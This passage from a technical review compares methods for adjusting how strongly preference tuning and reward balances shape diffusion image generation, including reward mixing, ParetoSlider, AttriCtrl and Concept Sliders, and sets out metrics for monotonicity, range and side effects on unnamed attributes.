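For $q = 0.5$, the force is 0.92 at $\beta = 1$ and 1.52 at $\beta = 0.5$. Doubling the strength of the $\beta = 1$ model instead gives 1.85, which is about a fifth too high. At $\beta = 0.1$, the force is already close to its maximum of 2, so halving the penalty again should have almost no effect, but doubling the strength gives 4. Cheng and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ in their experiments and warn that the method may fail if the penalty becomes very weak. The error from doubling the strength shrinks during generation because the final score becomes more predictable.

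They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ImageReward, used to measure how well an image fits its prompt, and on VILA, which predicts aesthetic quality. They trained on 25 prompts about coloured objects and tested on 1,000 similar ones. For comparison, they also tuned a separate model for each balance of the two scores. The table gives the weighted sum of the scores, calculated from the averages they report.

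| Weight on ImageReward | Base model | Separately tuned | Outputs mixed | One model drawn per step | Weights averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.16 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | −0.18 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.23 | −0.08 |
| 0.8 | −0.20 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.14 |

Mixing outputs comes close to separate tuning but runs every tuned model at every step, so with two rewards a picture took 11.1 seconds instead of 5.5. The variant in the fifth column runs only one model per step, chosen at random with the user's weights as probabilities. The random choices average out over many steps, and a picture took 5.6 seconds. The variant doesn't work for strengths above 1, because the base model's weight, $1-\lambda$, is then negative and can't be a probability.

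Averaging weights did much worse here than in the experiments of Rame and colleagues, and it got worse as rewards were added. With four rewards, the average gain over the base model was 0.41 for mixed outputs and 0.05 for averaged weights. Reinforcement learning may have moved the copies too far apart. With LoRA, the result can also depend on which matrices one averages. For two copies, averaging the products $BA$ keeps half of each update, while averaging the $B$ and $A$ matrices separately keeps a quarter of each and adds two meaningless cross-terms.

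Cheng and colleagues tested the strength rule by comparing strengths up to 2 with models retrained at the corresponding penalties. The average ImageReward scores were close, and in some examples a strength above 1 corrected object colours that the tuned model had got wrong. However, they judged both rules mainly by the rewards used in training, so a higher strength could also mean more reward hacking. They tested the larger Stable Diffusion XL on only one prompt, "an orange colored sandwich". *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2026) develops the same idea of combining single-reward models during denoising.

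A strength control could let users turn the tuning down only for prompts that it makes worse. For example, Guo and colleagues found that DanceFlux draws angry faces badly, although its base model draws them fairly well. Setting the strength to zero would certainly help, since it restores the base model, but nobody appears to have measured how much of the tuned look remains at the strength where the model draws angry faces fairly well again.

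### One model that takes the balance as an input

Golan, Finkelson and colleagues (2026), in *ParetoSlider*, train a single model to respond to the reward weights directly. The name refers to the Pareto front, the set of trade-offs where no reward can improve without another getting worse. Their text-to-image version adds a LoRA and two small networks to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a diffusion transformer. One network adds the weights $w$ to the model's encoding of the noise level. The other turns them into a vector $\delta(w)$, which every transformer block adds to its image activations $h$:

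$$h \leftarrow h + g \odot \delta(w) .$$

The block already uses the multipliers $g$ to scale its own updates. The two networks add about 7 million parameters, less than 0.5% of the model. A variant that applied the weights only after the last block was highly prone to reward hacking.

ParetoSlider trains the model with DiffusionNFT. For each prompt, the program draws random weights for the rewards, sometimes putting all the weight on one, and the model generates a group of pictures under those weights. The program normalises each reward within the group, computes a separate DiffusionNFT loss for each and takes the weighted sum. On six A100 processors, a fixed-weight run took 17.3 minutes per epoch, and ParetoSlider with two rewards took 0.7 minutes more. Twelve epochs of ParetoSlider take about 3.6 hours, compared with 17 hours for five separate fixed-weight models.

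Normalising each reward separately, as in the Arena recipe, keeps a reward with a wide spread from dominating the others. When Golan and colleagues combined the rewards before computing the loss, the model jumped from one style to the other with no intermediate styles. They also argue that separate losses help by limiting extreme normalised scores for each reward individually. That can't explain their result, because the limit was 5 and no normalised score can exceed $\sqrt{23}$, about 4.8, in a group of 24 or fewer pictures.

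ParetoSlider's main test trades photorealism against sketch style. It compares ParetoSlider with mixed outputs and averaged weights at 21 settings, using judges that were not used as training rewards. The table gives the photorealism score followed by the sketch score. Each separately trained model optimised a fixed sum of the two rewards.

| Method | Sketch weight 0 | Sketch weight 0.25 | Sketch weight 0.5 | Sketch weight 0.75 | Sketch weight 1 |
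|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParetoSlider | 0.63 / 0.14 | 0.62 / 0.14 | 0.50 / 0.16 | 0.20 / 0.19 | 0.16 / 0.20 |
| Outputs mixed | 0.65 / 0.13 | 0.56 / 0.15 | 0.25 / 0.16 | 0.10 / 0.17 | 0.07 / 0.19 |
| Weights averaged | 0.65 / 0.13 | 0.59 / 0.14 | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.09 / 0.20 | 0.07 / 0.19 |
| Separately trained | 0.65 / 0.13 | 0.12 / 0.18 | 0.10 / 0.19 | 0.07 / 0.20 | 0.07 / 0.19 |

At equal weights, ParetoSlider's pictures score twice as high for photorealism as those from mixed outputs, with the same sketch score. Most of this gap comes from where on the slider each method switches between the two styles. With a sketch weight of 0.35, mixed outputs score 0.45 for photorealism and 0.16 for sketch, close to ParetoSlider's 0.50 and 0.16. ParetoSlider's advantage is clearer among pictures with a sketch score of 0.19, where the best photorealism score is 0.30 for ParetoSlider, 0.13 for averaged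 weights and 0.07 for mixed outputs.

The slider also responds unevenly, and over half of its effect occurs within 15% of its range. Photorealism falls only from 0.63 to 0.58 as the sketch weight rises from 0 to 0.4, but drops from 0.56 to 0.30 between 0.45 and 0.6.

Golan and colleagues summarise the trade-off curves by hypervolume, the area of the score plane made up of points that at least one setting of the method matches or beats on both scores. With five settings for each trained method, the hypervolume was 0.024 for ParetoSlider, 0.010 for averaged weights and 0.007 for separately trained models. The separately trained models were a weak benchmark, because their output was already almost entirely sketches at a sketch weight of 0.25. Having a language model rewrite the prompt to be more photographic or more sketch-like gave 0.011. In image editing, where the trade-off is between following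 the instruction and preserving the original, ParetoSlider's lead over separately trained models was negligible (0.169 against 0.167).

Users also have to know which balance they want. *Premier* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement by learning a vector for each user from pictures they liked. For a new user with few pictures, it learns only how to mix existing users' vectors. Its images scored 0.69 on a model trained to predict individual taste, compared with 0.63 for the next best method. But the vector has no named parts, so users cannot see which preferences it contains or change just one.

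### Setting a single attribute

*AttriCtrl* (Chen, Duan et al., 2025) lets the user set brightness, detail, realism and safety to any value between 0 and 1. It keeps the generator, FLUX, frozen and trains a small encoder for each attribute. Each encoder turns the chosen value into 32 vectors and appends them to the prompt's vectors. The encoders learn from images with measured attributes, using the ordinary training loss, so they need no preference data.

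Brightness is the average brightness of the pixels. Detail is the entropy of the greyscale histogram, which is high when many shades occur about equally often. For realism, CLIP measures how much closer the image is to a description of a real photograph than to one of a cartoon. The safety score falls as the image gets closer to CLIP's representation of unsafe content. The researchers then replace each measurement with its rank in a balanced training set, so a brightness of 0.8 means brighter than about 80% of those images.

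To test accuracy, they generated pictures for 5,440 prompts with random targets and measured the average distance between the target and the result:

| Method | Brightness | Detail | Realism | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| number written in the prompt | 0.279 | 0.414 | 0.271 | 0.329 |
| editing model given the number | 0.274 | 0.411 | 0.267 | 0.325 |
| AttriCtrl | 0.206 | 0.360 | 0.251 | 0.300 |

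These errors are large. If the targets are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a generator that always hit 0.5 would have an average error of 0.25, and only brightness has a lower error than that. The control can still move pictures in the right direction, because a generator whose pictures are all rather detailed will miss low targets even if lowering the target reduces the detail. In a study with ten participants and 100 comparisons, people chose AttriCtrl's sequences as the most natural progression 85.7% of the time. The number therefore works for making an attribute stronger or weaker, but not for reliably reaching a given percentile.

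LoRA-based sliders control an attribute through a small weight change with an adjustable scale, $W' = W + \alpha BA$. *Concept Sliders* (2023) introduced them, using pairs of opposite descriptions instead of measurements. To train an age slider, for example, the program asks the frozen base model for noise estimates with the prompts "person", "old person" and "young person", and trains the LoRA to predict

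$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) + \eta\,\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c_+) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c_-)\bigr]$$

when it sees only the neutral prompt $c$. The constant $\eta$ sets the size of the push. If the three estimates are 0.20, 0.26 and 0.18 and $\eta$ is 1, the target is 0.28. A positive $\alpha$ then makes people older and a negative one makes them younger. To keep other attributes fixed, the method can name them in both opposite prompts, for example by adding the same ethnicity to each, so that they cancel in the difference.

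A slider can start acting partway through generation. *FreeSliders* (2025), which uses Concept Sliders as a baseline, keeps the original weights until a chosen step and then switches on the LoRA. *CASL* (2026) does the same in its tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, switching on a rank-4 LoRA, trained for 1,000 iterations, halfway through the noise scale. The early steps settle the layout, so a late start protects the layout but also limits the slider's effect on composition.

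Concept Sliders can change attributes they were not meant to. *VIBE* (2026), which describes an image editor, used them on Stable Diffusion XL to produce pairs of training pictures. It therefore discarded pairs in which the person's apparent gender changed or, for sliders unrelated to age, the estimated age shifted by more than three years.

The most recent successor, *Measured Sliders* (2026), trains several LoRAs together using differentiable measurements of the finished picture. Its loss rewards the requested change and penalises changes in the other measurements. On FLUX, a slider defined by text barely changed the direction of the light, whereas the measured slider followed the requested direction with a correlation of 0.995. On 553 prompts, it was 3.3 times as selective as the strongest slider from other work. The method only works for attributes that a differentiable formula or network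 can measure. *SliderEdit++* (2026) tries to make sliders for image editing smoother, more consistent and more independent of one another.

### Whether a control survives preference tuning

A slider trained on a base model can be added to a tuned version, since the slider and the tuning both change the same weight matrices. If both changes are small, their effects should roughly add up. But tuning may have already shifted the attribute that the slider controls. Suppose a slider adds 0.1 to brightness per unit, on a scale that ends at 1. Three units take a base model from 0.5 to 0.8, but they would take a tuned model that starts at 0.8 past the end of the scale. Tuning may also weaken the features that the slider acts on.

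No published experiment appears to test an attribute slider before and after preference tuning. The nearest evidence comes from Wang, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-NPO*, who trained a weight change on preference pairs with the winner and loser swapped. They used the resulting model for the pass without a prompt in classifier-free guidance, so that guidance would steer away from pictures people dislike. The weights for that pass are

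$$\theta_{\text{neg}} = \theta + a\,\eta + b\,\delta ,$$

where $\theta$ is the base model, $\eta$ here stands for the change from ordinary preference tuning, $\delta$ for the change from the swapped pairs, and $a$ and $b$ lie between 0 and 1.

The weight change $\delta$ raised PickScore on every version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 tested: by 0.51 on the base model, by 0.45 to 0.60 on the version tuned with Diffusion-DPO, and by 0.42 to 0.50 on DreamShaper, a customised version. A separately learned weight change can therefore keep its effect after tuning. However, $\delta$ encodes overall preference rather than a named attribute, and the results are reward-model scores.

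The same work shows why the two passes must stay similar. Guidance multiplies the prompted estimate by $s$ and subtracts $s-1$ times the unprompted estimate. If the two had independent noise of variance 1, the result would have a variance of $s^2 + (s-1)^2$, or 85 at a scale of 7. Keeping part of $\eta$ in the unprompted pass prevents the estimates from differing that much. The strength of the tuning can also differ between the passes. Wang and colleagues got higher reward scores by using the DPO-tuned model for the prompted pass and a mix of 60% tuned and 40% base weights for the unprompted pass than by using the tuned model for both.

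Speed-up LoRAs offer further indirect evidence. According to the survey *Efficient Diffusion Models* (2025), developers can give customised models a LoRA that reduces the number of denoising steps and still keep image quality. A simple direct test would be to run the same slider on a base model and its tuned version, with the same prompts and noise, and compare both the starting level and the change per unit.

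### Measuring control

*TokenDial* (2026), which concerns video, defines a good slider as one that, with the prompt and noise held fixed, changes an attribute progressively and monotonically while preserving layout and identity. Researchers can use three measurements to check whether a slider meets this definition.

**Monotonic response** means that moving the slider up always changes the attribute in the same direction. Researchers often report Spearman's rank correlation between the setting and the measured attribute, which is 1 if the order is perfect. It ignores the size of the steps, so ParetoSlider gets a perfect score despite its sudden drop in the middle. Averaging across prompts first can also hide erratic responses. If the attribute rises smoothly for half of the prompts and jumps up and down at random for the rest, the average may still rise smoothly. *Measured Sliders* reports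 a stricter test, the share of individual sweeps that are monotonic.

**Range** is the difference between the attribute's values at the two ends of the slider. A control can be perfectly monotonic and still barely change the picture.

**Movement of other attributes** needs a common scale. If $\Delta a$ is the change in the target attribute, $\Delta b$ the change in an attribute that should stay fixed, and $s_a$ and $s_b$ their normal variation across pictures, one can calculate

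$$\text{leakage} = \frac{|\Delta b| / s_b}{|\Delta a| / s_a} .$$

If a smile slider raises smiling by 2 standard deviations and lowers apparent age by 0.5 standard deviations, the leakage is 0.5/2 = 0.25. Like the audits of reward models, this test detects only the side effects that someone chose to measure.

The table compares the methods on these measures. For the first three, the figures come from ParetoSlider's 21-setting test and are listed with photorealism first and sketch style second. A dash means none of the evidence above covers the measure.

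| Method | Monotonic response | Range | Movement of other attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 19 and 15 of 20 steps | 0.58 and 0.068 | general quality scores nearly flat |
| Diffusion Blend | 19 and 16 of 20 steps | 0.58 and 0.063 | – |
| ParetoSlider | 19 and 19 of 20 steps | 0.48 and 0.064 | general quality scores nearly flat |
| AttriCtrl | – | – | more realism also adds some detail |
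| Concept Sliders | – | – | age and gender can shift |
| Measured Sliders | 98.9% of sweeps | – | 3.3 times as selective as the best rival |

The steps in the wrong direction in the first three rows were tiny, at most 0.006 points. The evidence is weakest for the last column, because faces, colours or layout could change while the quality score stays flat, and nobody measured those changes for the sliders that trade one reward against another.

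### What a reward slider's label hides

A slider labelled with a reward changes whatever that reward responds to. Golan and colleagues acknowledge this, giving the example of a sketch reward that responds to any greyscale picture. A less obvious case is their photorealism reward, which is PickScore with a prompt asking for a photorealistic snapshot. PickScore gives attractive faces higher scores, so moving the slider towards photorealism may also make faces more attractive, but the experiments did not measure this.

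Changing the strength of preference tuning doesn't separate its effect on sharpness from its effect on attractiveness. If full strength raises sharpness by 0.4 and attractiveness by 0.3, half strength raises them by roughly 0.2 and 0.15. Mixing rewards helps only if the rewards have different biases. One could also tune a model on predicted attractiveness alone and give it a negative weight when mixing model outputs, but this is untested.

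Sliders based on measurements are easier to check, but their labels can mislead too. AttriCtrl's measure of detail depends only on how often each shade of grey occurs, so a smooth gradient from black to white gets the highest possible score. Its realism control also adds detail, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the richer texture of photographs in the training data. Of its four controls, brightness has the label least likely to mislead, because it means nearly the same thing as the measurement.

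Rame and colleagues argue that letting users choose the balance between rewards is fairer and more transparent than having engineers fix it before training. This is a good reason to expose the reward weights, since users who dislike a reward's effect can at least turn it down, but they have to notice the effect first. Someone who moves a slider from "sketch" to "photo" will see the style change at once but may never notice that the people have also become younger. Developers could check for such side effects by generating the same portraits at each setting and measuring age, gender and skin tone along with the attribute named on the slider.
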